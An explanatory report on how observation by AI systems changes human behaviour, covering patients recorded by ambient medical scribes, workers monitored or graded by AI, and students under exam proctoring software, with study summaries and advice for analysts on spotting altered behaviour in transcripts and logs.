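Doctors differ in how much they change their speech for the scribe. Most of the Toronto doctors tended to talk as they normally would and correct the note afterwards, while others worked clinical terms into the conversation, sometimes awkwardly. The same doctor could also switch between the two approaches within a single visit. Doctors in the Dutch study had two weeks to practise but still did not say their examination findings in enough detail for the software to summarise them properly.

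Some doctors leave findings out of the recorded conversation because hearing them would frighten the patient. One Toronto doctor felt a lump and told the patient that it needed investigation. The doctor later wrote in the note that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. "I would never say that to her," she said. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a surgery professor in Minnesota, told KFF Health News that she also waits until after the visit to record things that might worry a patient during an uncomfortable examination.

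This is probably not reactivity, because a doctor without a scribe would also have kept such thoughts from the patient and typed them privately. The scribe does change when the doctor writes them down, and a doctor who waits until the evening may forget some. Because the doctor doesn't say these thoughts aloud, the most serious findings are among the most likely to be missing from the transcripts. A model trained to predict a doctor's level of concern from the conversation alone would receive only the mild version.

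The scribe can also change which questions the doctor asks. Psychiatrists in Dubai said that, with no notes to take, they had time to ask about past trauma and take a fuller history. That could lead to more disclosure even if patients felt slightly less at ease. But every psychiatrist did the AI-assisted consultations second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A Toronto doctor said that when typing notes, they had sometimes realised they had missed a group of questions because the note looked short. Without that prompt, a symptom may be absent from the transcript because nobody asked about it, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the patient withheld it.

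AI scribes may increase or reduce small talk. One of the Toronto doctors has more time for it now that the software does the typing. A Dutch doctor became less likely to chat, because the summaries got worse when the conversation wandered.

### Which visits get recorded

Doctors who use an AI scribe often leave it off. Only two of the 17 in Toronto used one at every visit, and nine used it at most visits. Medical Economics cites a survey of 598 British family doctors in which scribe users turned them on for an average of 60 per cent of consultations. At Kaiser, 7,260 doctors recorded about 2.5 million visits in 14 months, or roughly 350 each. A doctor who sees 15 patients a day reaches that number in about five weeks. Doctors joined at different times, but many of their visits probably went unrecorded for reasons unrelated to the 0.5 per cent who refused.

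Some of those reasons, such as forgetting to press the button, are harmless, but others are closely tied to what the patient has come to discuss. The Toronto doctor often does not bring up the scribe at very sensitive appointments, and some of the New York clinicians told Lawrence and colleagues that they relied on a "gut feeling" about "the patients who won't like it". Nobody asks these patients, so they are not counted among the refusals. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors suspected that the scribe affected what patients disclosed, so at least some doctors have a motive to switch it off in the visits where patients would be most likely to withhold information. The remaining recordings could then show little reactivity only because the visits most prone to it are missing.

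Language also affects which consultations are recorded. A New York doctor did not use the scribe with a patient who had a heavy accent and had asked whether it would understand him. Three-quarters of another doctor's patients spoke Spanish, which the product did not support. Transcripts from such clinics would underrepresent these patients even if all of them were willing to be recorded.

When clinicians leave the scribe off, they still write notes, but without a recording nobody can check whether the patient spoke more freely.

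### Why medical notes cannot settle what patients said

Health systems have far more notes than recordings, so researchers have used notes as evidence. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), published in *JAMA Psychiatry*, compared 20,302 notes from annual primary care visits in two Massachusetts hospital systems. The visits were of four kinds: with an AI scribe, with a human scribe, without a scribe in the same period, and before the AI scribe was introduced. The researchers matched the visits on patients' social and clinical characteristics and used GPT-4o, a language model, to estimate the level of psychiatric symptoms in each note.

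Notes from visits with an AI scribe had higher levels of symptoms in all six categories than notes from the other groups. But these visits were less likely to lead to a psychiatric intervention, meaning a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription. Compared with visits without a scribe in the same period, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). If 20 in 100 visits without a scribe led to an intervention, this ratio would mean that about 17 in 100 visits with a scribe did.

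A doctor who types may leave out a remark about poor sleep that the software includes, so the extra symptoms in the notes do not show that patients became more open. The table below gives invented figures for 100 patients, in which the number of notes mentioning low mood always rises from 20 to 27.

| Situation | Patients who mention low mood | Share of mentions that reach the note | Notes that mention low mood |
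|---|---|---|---|
| No scribe | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| AI scribe, patients hold back | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| AI scribe, patients talk as before | 40 | 67.5% | 27 |
| AI scribe, patients are more open | 54 | 50% | 27 |

Anyone who sees only the notes cannot tell the last three rows apart. They would also need to know either how many patients mentioned low mood or how often those mentions were recorded, and the scribe can change both.

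The lower rate of intervention is just as hard to interpret. Patients might have mentioned mild symptoms and kept back the serious ones. Doctors might have thought less about symptoms they did not have to write down themselves. Doctors might also have left the scribe off when they expected a difficult conversation about mental health, and then the visits with a scribe would include fewer patients who needed treatment. Matching helps with this last problem only if the patients' earlier records showed the difference.

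Human-scribed visits did not differ significantly from visits without a scribe (odds ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.11). The fall may still not be specific to AI. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of scribe overlap, and a significant result for only one of them does not by itself show that they differ. Showing a difference would require a direct comparison of interventions after AI-scribed and human-scribed visits.

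Van Linschoten and colleagues also examined notes, comparing 264 consultations before 12 Dutch doctors adopted a scribe with 271 afterwards. The later notes contained more of the patient's account and less of what the doctor found. They had 12 per cent more "signs" and 20 per cent fewer "symptoms", but the study used these words in an unusual way. Its "signs" included where a complaint was, when it began and how it had developed, which are mostly things that patients report. Its "symptoms" were examination findings and measurements, such as pulse and temperature. The later notes also contained 18 per cent more details of the plan.

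The interviews suggest why the notes contained fewer examination findings than before, even after the doctors had added to the drafts. The doctors often did not say their findings aloud in enough detail, so the software left them out and the doctors had to type them in. Van Linschoten and colleagues suggest that doctors put less effort into this part once the software had written the rest. If so, the change in the notes came from how the doctors wrote and is weak evidence about how the patients talked.

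An observer also timed every consultation in both periods, so patients in the first period already had an outsider following the visit. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a scribe to an observed consultation. If the observer had made some patients more guarded, the study would underestimate the effect of introducing a scribe into an ordinary consultation.

AI scribes also reword what people say. In the Dubai simulation, a psychiatrist asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the software wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". Clinicians may then reword the draft. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared 71,173 pairs of AI-drafted and finalised note sections to study how clinicians replace patients' everyday language with professional terms. A researcher who searches finished notes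 for the words patients use could therefore miss many disclosures.

Medical Economics describes an evaluation in which doctors reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes and found omissions in 18 per cent, invented content in 11.5 per cent and accidental inclusions in 9.3 per cent. Most of these errors were minor, and 94.7 per cent of the notes had no significant error. But even minor errors can seriously distort research data. If the software leaves out a passing remark about drinking, the patient's treatment may not change, but a study of disclosure would wrongly count the patient as having said nothing about it.

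### Trials that could compare the conversations

Large trials of AI scribes have mostly not measured whether being recorded changes how people behave. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), the UCLA trial, studied paperwork and burnout by randomly assigning 238 doctors in 14 specialties to three groups, two of which used a scribe. *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, a follow-up registered in ISRCTN, measures communication by patients' ratings, which cannot show what patients left out. Another randomised trial, summarised by Consultant360, followed 66 practitioners for 24 weeks and measured their well-being, the time they spent on notes, and the quality and coding of the documentation.

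In a smaller study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers watched nine clinicians in 78 consultations with a scribe and 91 without. Four clinicians began with the scribe and five without it, which reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of practice for an effect of the software. But this was a time-motion study, which measures how long people spend on each task, so it could show that a consultation became shorter but not which topics were left out.

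Duke University's *Ambient Digital Scribes Populating Clinical Notes* came closest to comparing what is said in visits with and without a scribe. According to its registry entry, researchers planned to audio-record clinicians in usual care before they started using a scribe, and to code recorded visits for empathic responses, signs of active listening, the number of questions patients asked and the length of the visit. The entry lists the study as completed, with 261 patients, but gives no results. The planned measures don't include sensitive disclosures, although researchers could count them from the recordings.

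Even then, the comparison would be limited, because researchers can listen to visits without a scribe only if they record them too. Suppose that 80 of 100 heavy drinkers would disclose their drinking in an unrecorded visit, 62 would do so in front of a research recorder, and 60 in front of a recorder and an AI scribe. The study would show a difference of two, although 20 fewer patients disclosed their drinking than would have in an unrecorded visit. That difference would measure the effect of adding an AI scribe to a recorded visit, which helps determine whether AI itself matters, but it would leave out most of the change from an unrecorded visit.

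Audio recording without AI seems to raise similar concerns. In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, most clinicians who had audio-recorded home visits for research reported little effect on communication, but some thought patients might be less willing to discuss sensitive topics, and a few noticed patients becoming self-conscious. Some clinicians also said recording made them slow down and pay more attention to detail. These are impressions, like those of the Toronto doctors, but no software was drafting a note. Much of what doctors attribute to the AI scribe may therefore be a reaction to being recorded.

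A trial could switch the scribe on or off at random and ask patients afterwards what they had told the doctor, which would avoid recording the "off" visits. For both groups, researchers could compare these answers with what patients wrote about their drinking on a confidential form that the doctor does not see, though the form would still rely on self-report.

### What to check in a set of transcripts

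Anyone who receives a set of consultation transcripts should first check what the files contain, because they may be the speech recogniser's output, the AI's draft or the note that the clinician signed. Even a supposedly verbatim transcript may omit an "um" or a silence before an answer. Seuren and colleagues point out that such hesitations can reveal discomfort, which makes them useful for detecting withheld information. If the clinic has kept the audio, comparing a random sample of transcripts with it will show how much the software removes.

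The next task is to count the missing visits, ideally from a record of every eligible appointment that shows whether the clinician offered the scribe, the patient declined it, or someone switched it off partway through. Clinics often record only refusals. The analyst can then compare the reasons for booking across all appointments with those in the transcripts. If 4 per cent of all appointments are for sexual health but only 1 per cent of the transcripts are, most of those visits are missing. The analyst should make the same comparison by language, by clinician, and for new and returning patients.

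Analysts also need to know when each recording started and stopped. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians confirmed consent before they began recording and stopped at the end of the visit, so the recordings left out anything a patient said while deciding whether to agree or on the way out. A 12-minute recording of a 20-minute appointment may be missing the part that the patient found hardest to say. Analysts need the exact wording and date of any notice to patients, partly because more detailed wording can make patients less likely to agree. They also need to know whether staff explained the scribe in person or relied on a sign.

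Many patterns in the text have more than one possible cause, and other records can help to separate them.

| Pattern in the transcripts | Possible causes | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients mention drug use | Patients withheld it, doctors did not ask, or the scribe was off at those visits | Confidential questionnaires, the doctors' questions in the transcripts, reasons for unrecorded appointments |
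| Doctors name many body parts and normal findings | Doctors were speaking for the microphone | Recordings of the same doctors from before they used a scribe |
| A serious finding is in the signed note but not in the transcript | The doctor added it later, or someone paused the recording | Times of edits and pauses |
| A patient seems to have an unexpected illness | The remark was about a relative, or the software made a mistake | Audio, speaker labels, earlier medical records |

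The first row needs the most care. If a patient denies using drugs when the doctor asks but reports using them on a confidential form, that is fairly direct evidence that the patient withheld something. It does not show that the scribe was the reason, since the patient might have given the same answer without one. To examine the scribe's effect, the analyst needs similar forms from visits without a scribe. If 30 per cent of patients who report drug use on the form deny it to the doctor with the scribe on, and 25 per cent do so with it off, the scribe could plausibly explain at most the difference of five percentage points, provided that the two groups of patients are alike and the doctors ask equally often.

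The last row can involve people who never agreed to be recorded. One man in Toronto brought his wife along and told the doctor that her leg also hurt, and the software added her complaint to his note. Doctors can usually correct such errors because they know who was in the room. An analyst who has only the text may count one patient with two complaints, so they should check any visit with more than two speakers before using it.

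## Employees monitored or judged by AI

A patient can usually decline an AI scribe, but an employee who objects to monitoring may have to find another job. The employee's pay can also depend on the AI's assessment. Some systems monitor work continuously, for instance by logging keystrokes or listening to calls. Others judge only finished work, as when a language model grades a report. Employees judged only on finished work can experiment, make mistakes and look things up unseen, so this kind of review may change their behaviour differently from continuous monitoring.

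### When an AI judges finished work

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested judgement without monitoring. In November 2024 they paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told 105 workers, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would score the captions, and the other 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Both expected a judge, so the experiment estimates only the effect of the judge being an AI rather than a person. Workers received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its picture among captions with the same judge, so a lenient judge would not have raised anyone's pay.

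Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were, for a total of up to 9 points.

| Average result | Workers told a person would judge | Workers told ChatGPT would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length of caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
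| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The first three rows show measured behaviour. Workers wrote more for the AI judge and spent less time on it. The share of their captions containing pasted text was also 9.7 percentage points higher, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign that they were using outside tools such as ChatGPT. That difference is less certain than the total of 4,160 captions might suggest, because it depends heavily on a small number of workers. 26 people pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and they produced roughly three-quarters of the captions with pasted text.

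Almog and colleagues conclude that workers who expected an AI judge wrote worse captions, by between 12.1 and 20.5 per cent of a standard deviation depending on whether ChatGPT or graduate students did the grading. These figures adjust for caption length. Without that adjustment, ChatGPT gave lower grades to the workers who expected it to judge them, but the graduate students gave those workers slightly higher grades.

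Adjusting for length changes the students' verdict because they liked long captions. They gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters in captions written for the AI judge should have added about 0.22 points. Those captions scored only 0.10 points higher, about 0.12 less than expected. ChatGPT rewarded length half as much, so the same adjustment widens its gap from 0.27 points to about 0.38.

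Adjusting for length is risky here because the choice of judge changed the length. Suppose that keen workers write longer and better captions than ordinary workers, and that everyone writes 22 characters more for an AI. Captions of 251 characters written for the AI would then come from less keen workers than captions of the same length written for a person. The AI group would look worse even if the AI judge had made nobody's captions worse. The adjusted result therefore shows that captions of equal length were worse in the AI group, but not that the AI judge made workers' captions worse overall. The students' unadjusted grades suggest that it may not have.

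An employer might accept somewhat worse captions because AI grading is much cheaper. In this experiment, it cost $11.67 and took a day to write and run the program, while the three students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each.

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people tried to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft in three ten-minute rounds. A manager's avatar watched them throughout, then rated them and set their pay, whereas the captioning workers received no grades as they went along. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI system that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, and another trained on ratings of gameplay videos paid 11.

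Workers reported significantly lower motivation under the second AI system than under human managers, but not under the first. They reported this before each round, and it may not match how hard they worked. The confidence interval for the first system's effect, −0.20 to 0.05, includes the fall of 0.14 found for the second, so the two may have had similar effects. Both systems also paid less than the human managers, so the experiment cannot separate the reaction to an AI from the reaction to lower pay.

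### When the monitoring is continuous

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), 157 students worked in groups in a video meeting to think of themes for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was, although the "AI Technology Feed" in the meeting was an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group got a message saying it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to list attractions alone. Students with the AI monitor listed 6.1 on average, and those with the human monitor listed 8.4.

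In that study, the assistant came and went and spoke to the students, while the AI feed stayed in the meeting and sent text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a second experiment with 117 people, and the gap narrowed to 6.2 ideas against 7.7. The standardised difference was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.80, so the true effect could be very small or quite large.

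Schlund and Zitek interpret the shorter lists as resistance to the AI. Participants with the AI monitor reported feeling less autonomous, but this did not explain how many ideas they produced. Participants may instead have been distracted, or discouraged by a message that seemed unfair. One student complained that the AI "went off" when people were only trying to think.

Workers produced more for an AI judge in the captioning experiment, but students produced less under an AI monitor in this one. The captioning workers could earn a bonus on every picture and heard no criticism, while the students had just received a reprimand. No experiment here varied only the timing of the observation, so it is unclear whether monitoring itself caused the drop.

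Studies of actual jobs mostly compare electronic monitoring with none, and many predate current AI. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, and half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. The table shows the average correlations with monitoring, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

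| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Misconduct, such as loafing or wasting resources | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. Most of the field studies did not assign monitoring at random, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Employers may monitor staff more closely where misconduct is already common or the job is already stressful. The misconduct figures come from employees' reports about themselves or their co-workers.

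Monitoring may raise or lower performance in a given workplace, even though the average correlation between the two is almost zero. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so in any one workplace it could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of a 2023 paper by Ravid, White and colleagues, found no increase in performance when monitoring had no explicit purpose. Workers had more positive attitudes when organisations monitored them more openly and less invasively. In an earlier meta-analysis, Carroll (2006) found that more monitoring went with better performance, but studied monitoring as a way of giving feedback. When Siegel and colleagues looked only at systems that gave feedback, the correlation with performance was 0.05,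 with an interval that still included zero, while the correlation with stress rose to 0.27.

### When changed behaviour is the purpose

Employers can object that reactivity benefits them, even if it is a problem for researchers. A company that installs cameras in its lorries does so to make drivers put their phones away and drive more safely, and it has little interest in how they would drive unobserved.

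An experiment at a fundraising company supports this argument, although people did the monitoring. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied the company's 16 call centres, where staff earned more for obtaining more pledges and so had a reason to invent some. Head office rang back a sample of donors and deducted failed pledges from the caller's count. Staff did not know how large the sample was, but they could guess from the number of failures reported to them each week.

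In 1994 the company raised the true checking rate to 25 per cent at four centres but told staff about only some of the results. At times it reported none, so the checks seemed to have stopped. Neither the staff nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could therefore count false pledges as accurately when staff seemed to be unobserved as when they knew about the checks. Few workplace studies measure unobserved behaviour this well.

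Cheating increased when the checks seemed to stop. Suspicious pledges included those where the supposed donor denied having promised anything. When a centre's visible checking rate was zero, the ratio of suspicious to confirmed pledges rose by about 0.03 the following week, compared with an average of 0.02 over the whole study. Pledges that donors had made and then regretted did not jump similarly at the first centre to have no visible checks, which suggests that staff were inventing pledges rather than having an unlucky week.

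The response varied a lot between people. At that first centre, only 16 of the 39 staff surveyed had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. Staff who thought well of the company reacted less. Each suspicious pledge that went unreported was followed by 0.89 more the next week among these staff, and by 1.60 more among the rest.

At this company, a recorded pledge was more likely to be real when staff knew that someone might ring the donor, so checking reduced both cheating and label errors. The experiment does not show whether an AI checker would have deterred more cheating than a human one.

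Other evidence for the employers' case is weaker or less direct. Siegel and colleagues describe a field experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target. Fuel use is a convincing measure because saving fuel is what the airline wants. *The Invisible Eye*, which reports two field studies of electronic monitoring, found that employees had better call-quality scores when they were assessed more often. Frequent assessment may have improved their calls, but employees may also have learned what earns points.

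### When people work for the measure

The employers' argument holds only if the measured behaviour is close to the work they want. Suppose a support team has 800 minutes a day for calls. Calls average eight minutes, so the team takes 100 a day and solves the customer's problem in 80 of them. The company then introduces software that rewards short calls. The average falls to six minutes and the team takes 133 calls a day, but it solves the problem in only 55 per cent of them, so the number of problems solved falls from 80 to about 73.

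These figures are invented, but real staff do cheat to score better on a measure. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) describes a field experiment at a call centre with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Paying staff according to how they ranked against their colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. The experiment varied pay, not monitoring, so its result applies most clearly to AI scores that decide bonuses.

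People may also hide good work from an observer. For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) placed three Chinese-born students undercover as assembly workers in a huge mobile phone factory in southern China. Managers could see across the whole floor, and workers could see them coming. The students' colleagues taught them shortcuts but told them not to use any when managers were near. One student thought a shortcut for applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the official method. Workers said explaining such improvements to managers took too much effort and could get them into trouble.

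Bernstein then put curtains around two randomly chosen production lines for five months, on both the day and night shifts, to test what would happen if managers could not see the workers. Output on those lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines barely changed, going from 219 to 218. Depending on the statistical model, the curtains raised output by about 15 to 25 units an hour. The workers had had plenty of time to get used to being visible, but it evidently still lowered their output.

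Only two lines had curtains, and workers said the curtain also made them feel more like a team, so privacy may not explain the whole gain. Engineers could still follow each line's output by computer, so the result gives no reason to stop counting output. The curtain hid the workers' methods, which suggests that watching how people work can reduce how much they produce, at least when they know better methods than the official ones.

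AI cameras could make this problem worse. A worker can switch to the official method for the few minutes a manager is walking past, but a camera may record them all day. The footage would then show mostly the slower official method, and an engineer studying it, or a developer training a model on it, could mistake that method for the workers' best.

### Calls, meetings and vehicles

None of these experiments tested a commercial product that scores calls, takes notes in meetings or films drivers. The closest is another of Schlund and Zitek's studies, in which 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. When the analysis of their calls was meant to evaluate them, their intention to quit averaged 5.20 out of 7 with an algorithm and 4.92 with a person, a difference that was not quite significant. When it was meant to help them improve, the averages were 4.34 and 4.55. The purpose mattered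 more than the type of observer, but these were stated intentions about an imaginary job.

If some employees left, their departure would also change the data. Suppose a call centre's average score rises from 70 to 75 in the year after it introduces AI scoring. Staff may have improved, or those who scored badly may have left. Comparing only staff who were there throughout helps to separate the two, although those who stayed may also have been the most willing to adapt. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers compliance* (2025), a three-wave survey of 435 European online workers, found that people who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust and saw their treatment as less fair. These findings are self-reported and do not show how many of the workers left or worked differently.

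An AI notetaker in a meeting resembles an ambient scribe, but the speaker's boss may read the transcript. An employee who doubts a plan might say nothing until the recording stops, and the transcript would then show more agreement than there was. Colleagues in the room may already discourage dissent, even without a notetaker. A company could estimate the notetaker's effect, as a clinic could with a scribe, by switching it on for a random half of meetings and asking attendees anonymously after each meeting whether they had withheld an objection.

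The main difficulty with driver cameras is that a driver's score can improve when their driving does not. A camera that flags phone use will record fewer flags if drivers put their phones away or if they learn to hold them out of view. Crash records would help to distinguish the two, though a small fleet may have too few crashes for a useful comparison. The company could also track something that isn't part of the score, such as sudden braking. If flags fall by half and sudden braking does not change, the drivers may have adapted to the camera without driving any more safely.

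### Signs of altered behaviour in workplace logs

Some altered records are too regular. On one line in Bernstein's factory, a worker wrote the hourly output on a board for managers to see, and the figure always matched the target of 240. The student working there thought the real output was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The line still met its target by the end of the day, so the daily total could be right while the hourly figures were wrong. Anyone using such a log to find out when workers get tired would see no sign of fatigue. If a machine also counts the output, comparing how much its figures and the handwritten ones vary should expose the problem.

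Targets can leave a different trace in the data. The fundraising staff earned a bonus for exceeding a pledge target, so a false pledge was worth most to someone just short of it. An analyst can plot how many people finish slightly below and slightly above such a target. A cluster just above it suggests that people are adjusting either their effort or their records. Checking a sample of the last few pledges before the target to see if they are real can show which.

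An outcome that employees cannot easily influence is also a useful check. Nagin and colleagues used the number of donors who had changed their minds. If false pledges and changes of mind had risen together, the cause might have been a poor list of donors. In a call centre, an analyst could compare the length of calls with the number of customers who ring back about the same problem. Shorter calls suggest a real improvement if repeat calls have not risen, but a large rise suggests that staff are hurrying customers off the phone.

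Output can also grow faster than the time spent on it. The captioning workers produced about 2.4 characters a second for the human judge and 3.0 for the AI. In an office log, a similar jump after an employer introduces AI scoring could mean that people are working faster, pasting text or padding their reports. Edit histories can show pasted text, and someone who doesn't know which period each report came from can grade a sample for quality. The grader should see the full reports, because trimming them to equal length would repeat the problem with the adjusted caption grades.

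If a quarter of the staff doubled their suspicious entries while the rest carried on as before, the average for the whole workforce would change only modestly. Plotting each person's figures before and after staff learned of the monitoring would show who had changed. The date of the announcement matters more than the date of installation. If the figures change only when the software goes live, weeks after the announcement, the cause may be that the new software counts differently.

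## Students watched by exam proctoring software

Universities use proctoring software to deter students from using forbidden help in exams. But the software may also make students nervous, and some may avoid exams that use it. Scores can therefore reflect more than what students know, and the software can flag students who aren't cheating.

### From the identity check to a decision

Before the exam, the software checks the candidate's identity, for example by scanning an ID card or using facial recognition. It may also require a webcam tour of the room and block other programs. During the exam, it records head and eye movements through the webcam, noises through the microphone, and keystrokes, pasted text and window changes on the computer.

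*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes how Proctorio, a widely used product, turns these signals into flags. The software measures how far each student's behaviour differs from the group average, counts the abnormalities, and combines weighted measurements into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, it treats 60 or more as high. Teachers can change the settings even after the exam, so the same recording could look suspicious in one course but not in another.

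A person usually makes the final decision but may see little of the exam. At HU, a university of applied sciences in Utrecht, reviewers watch only the moments the software flags, according to its *F.A.Q. – Online Proctoring*. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that flagged shifts of gaze, some only ten seconds long, in a single make-up exam. The software joined the flagged segments into a short video for a reviewer, and the instructors' procedure was to delete the original recording immediately to protect the student's privacy. A reviewer who sees only these clips cannot compare them with the student's behaviour in the rest of the exam.

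### Three reasons for lower scores

Students often score lower when software or a person watches them. Alessio, Malay and colleagues (2017) compared sections of an online course with 147 students and found that students in sections with proctoring software scored 17 points lower on average. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) found that scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points after two online courses introduced webcam proctoring. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cautions that this drop may result from a combination of less cheating, more stress and other changes between terms, including different students.

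The average effect across many studies is much smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies with 100,434 participants. Unproctored scores were higher by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31), or three points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15. The studies date from 2001 to 2017, before ChatGPT, and provide little evidence about current proctoring software.

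Steger and colleagues also found smaller score differences on tests whose answers were hard to find online. This points to cheating, because anxiety would probably lower scores on both kinds of test. A 2014 experiment by Karim and colleagues, which Scherrer and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern. It randomly assigned 295 people to take a test with or without video recording, and recording lowered scores only when the answers were easy to look up. But Bergmans and colleagues point out that 30 per cent withdrew from the recorded test and 19 per cent from the unrecorded one. The people who finished may therefore have differed between the groups, despite the random assignment.

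A university could separate all three causes by randomly choosing which consenting students are proctored, as a clinic could with a scribe, and by including both kinds of question. The table shows invented average scores out of 100.

| Students | Questions that are easy to look up | Questions that are hard to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse proctoring and take the exam without it | 84 | 62 |
| Agree, but take the exam without it | 78 | 66 |
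| Agree and take the exam with it | 68 | 63 |

Among students who agree to proctoring, it lowers scores by 10 points on questions whose answers are easy to find and by 3 points on the others. If anxiety lowers both scores equally and nobody can cheat on the second kind of question, anxiety explains 3 of the 10 points and reduced cheating explains 7. If a fifth of students refuse proctoring and leave the course when the university makes it compulsory, the average on the easy-to-find questions falls from 79.2 to 68, and selection accounts for 1.2 points of that fall.

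AI has made it harder to write cheat-proof questions. Researchers could instead use an exam room where invigilators already prevent most cheating, and switch the software on for a random half of the candidates. Any difference in scores would then come mostly from the strain or distraction the software adds to that caused by the invigilators.

The webcam experiment by Scherrer and colleagues included people who refused recording, but participants earned a fixed payment, so they had little reason to cheat. The recorded group scored slightly lower than people randomly assigned to no recording on memory, where cheating was easiest, and slightly higher on reasoning and processing speed. None of these differences was significant. Human reviewers still saw 3 of the 74 recorded people cheating.

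### Anxiety under observation

The best recent evidence that anxiety matters comes from a small study of 112 students in three online psychology courses. In *Watching you watching me*, McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin (2026) compared sections that were proctored online for only the first exam with sections that were never proctored. Proctored students scored lower even on open-book exams, where looking things up is not cheating, though other forbidden help was still possible. In a statistical analysis, test anxiety accounted for part of the difference. But poor preparation can make students both anxious and likely to do badly, so the analysis may have overstated the role of anxiety.

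Proctoring could also harm anxious students without changing the average. *21st Century Assessment* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2019) compared final exam scores in one course for 44 students watched by human proctors over webcam and 587 who took the exam in a testing centre. The two groups averaged 155 and 156 out of 200. Students who had reported more test anxiety at the start of term tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.17 across all students but −0.44 among those proctored by webcam.

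If the groups were otherwise alike, this pattern would mean that webcam proctoring lowered anxious students' scores and slightly raised those of calm students. But the difference between the correlations was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and the students were not randomly assigned. The proctors were also people, so the study cannot show how students react to AI.

Conijn and colleagues (2022), in *The fear of big brother*, studied the side effects of proctored exams during the pandemic. Students often felt scrutinised and less able to focus, according to the summary in *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026). These effects are self-reported, and the reports do not show how much the loss of focus lowered their marks.

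### The case for deterrence

Students' unobserved behaviour may be the wrong thing to measure in an exam. A researcher studying medical consultations wants to know what patients would say in private, but an examiner wants to know what students can do without help. If many students get help when nobody is watching, the proctored score is the better measure. Some anxiety may be acceptable, since exams in a hall make students nervous too.

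Many students probably do get help. A review by Newton and Essex, cited in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found that 29.9 per cent of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7 per cent during it. These figures are self-reported, and students may well under-report cheating.

Exam records from the years since ChatGPT's release provide stronger evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12.2 million responses to a mathematics placement test used at more than 400 American colleges. It compared word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6 per cent relative to graph problems when the test was not proctored,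 but did not detectably change when it was.

In a smaller set of randomly assigned questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, again relative to graph problems, rose by 85 per cent without proctoring and fell by 25 per cent with it. If half the students used to get a question right, about 65 per cent would now do so without proctoring and 43 per cent with it. A teacher who saw only the unproctored results would conclude that students were improving when they may have been getting worse.

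Anxiety is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to start affecting the two kinds of problem differently just when ChatGPT appeared. But Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use directly, and four of the five work for the company that owns the test. The proctors were people at campus testing centres, so the results are evidence about supervision in general rather than proctoring software.

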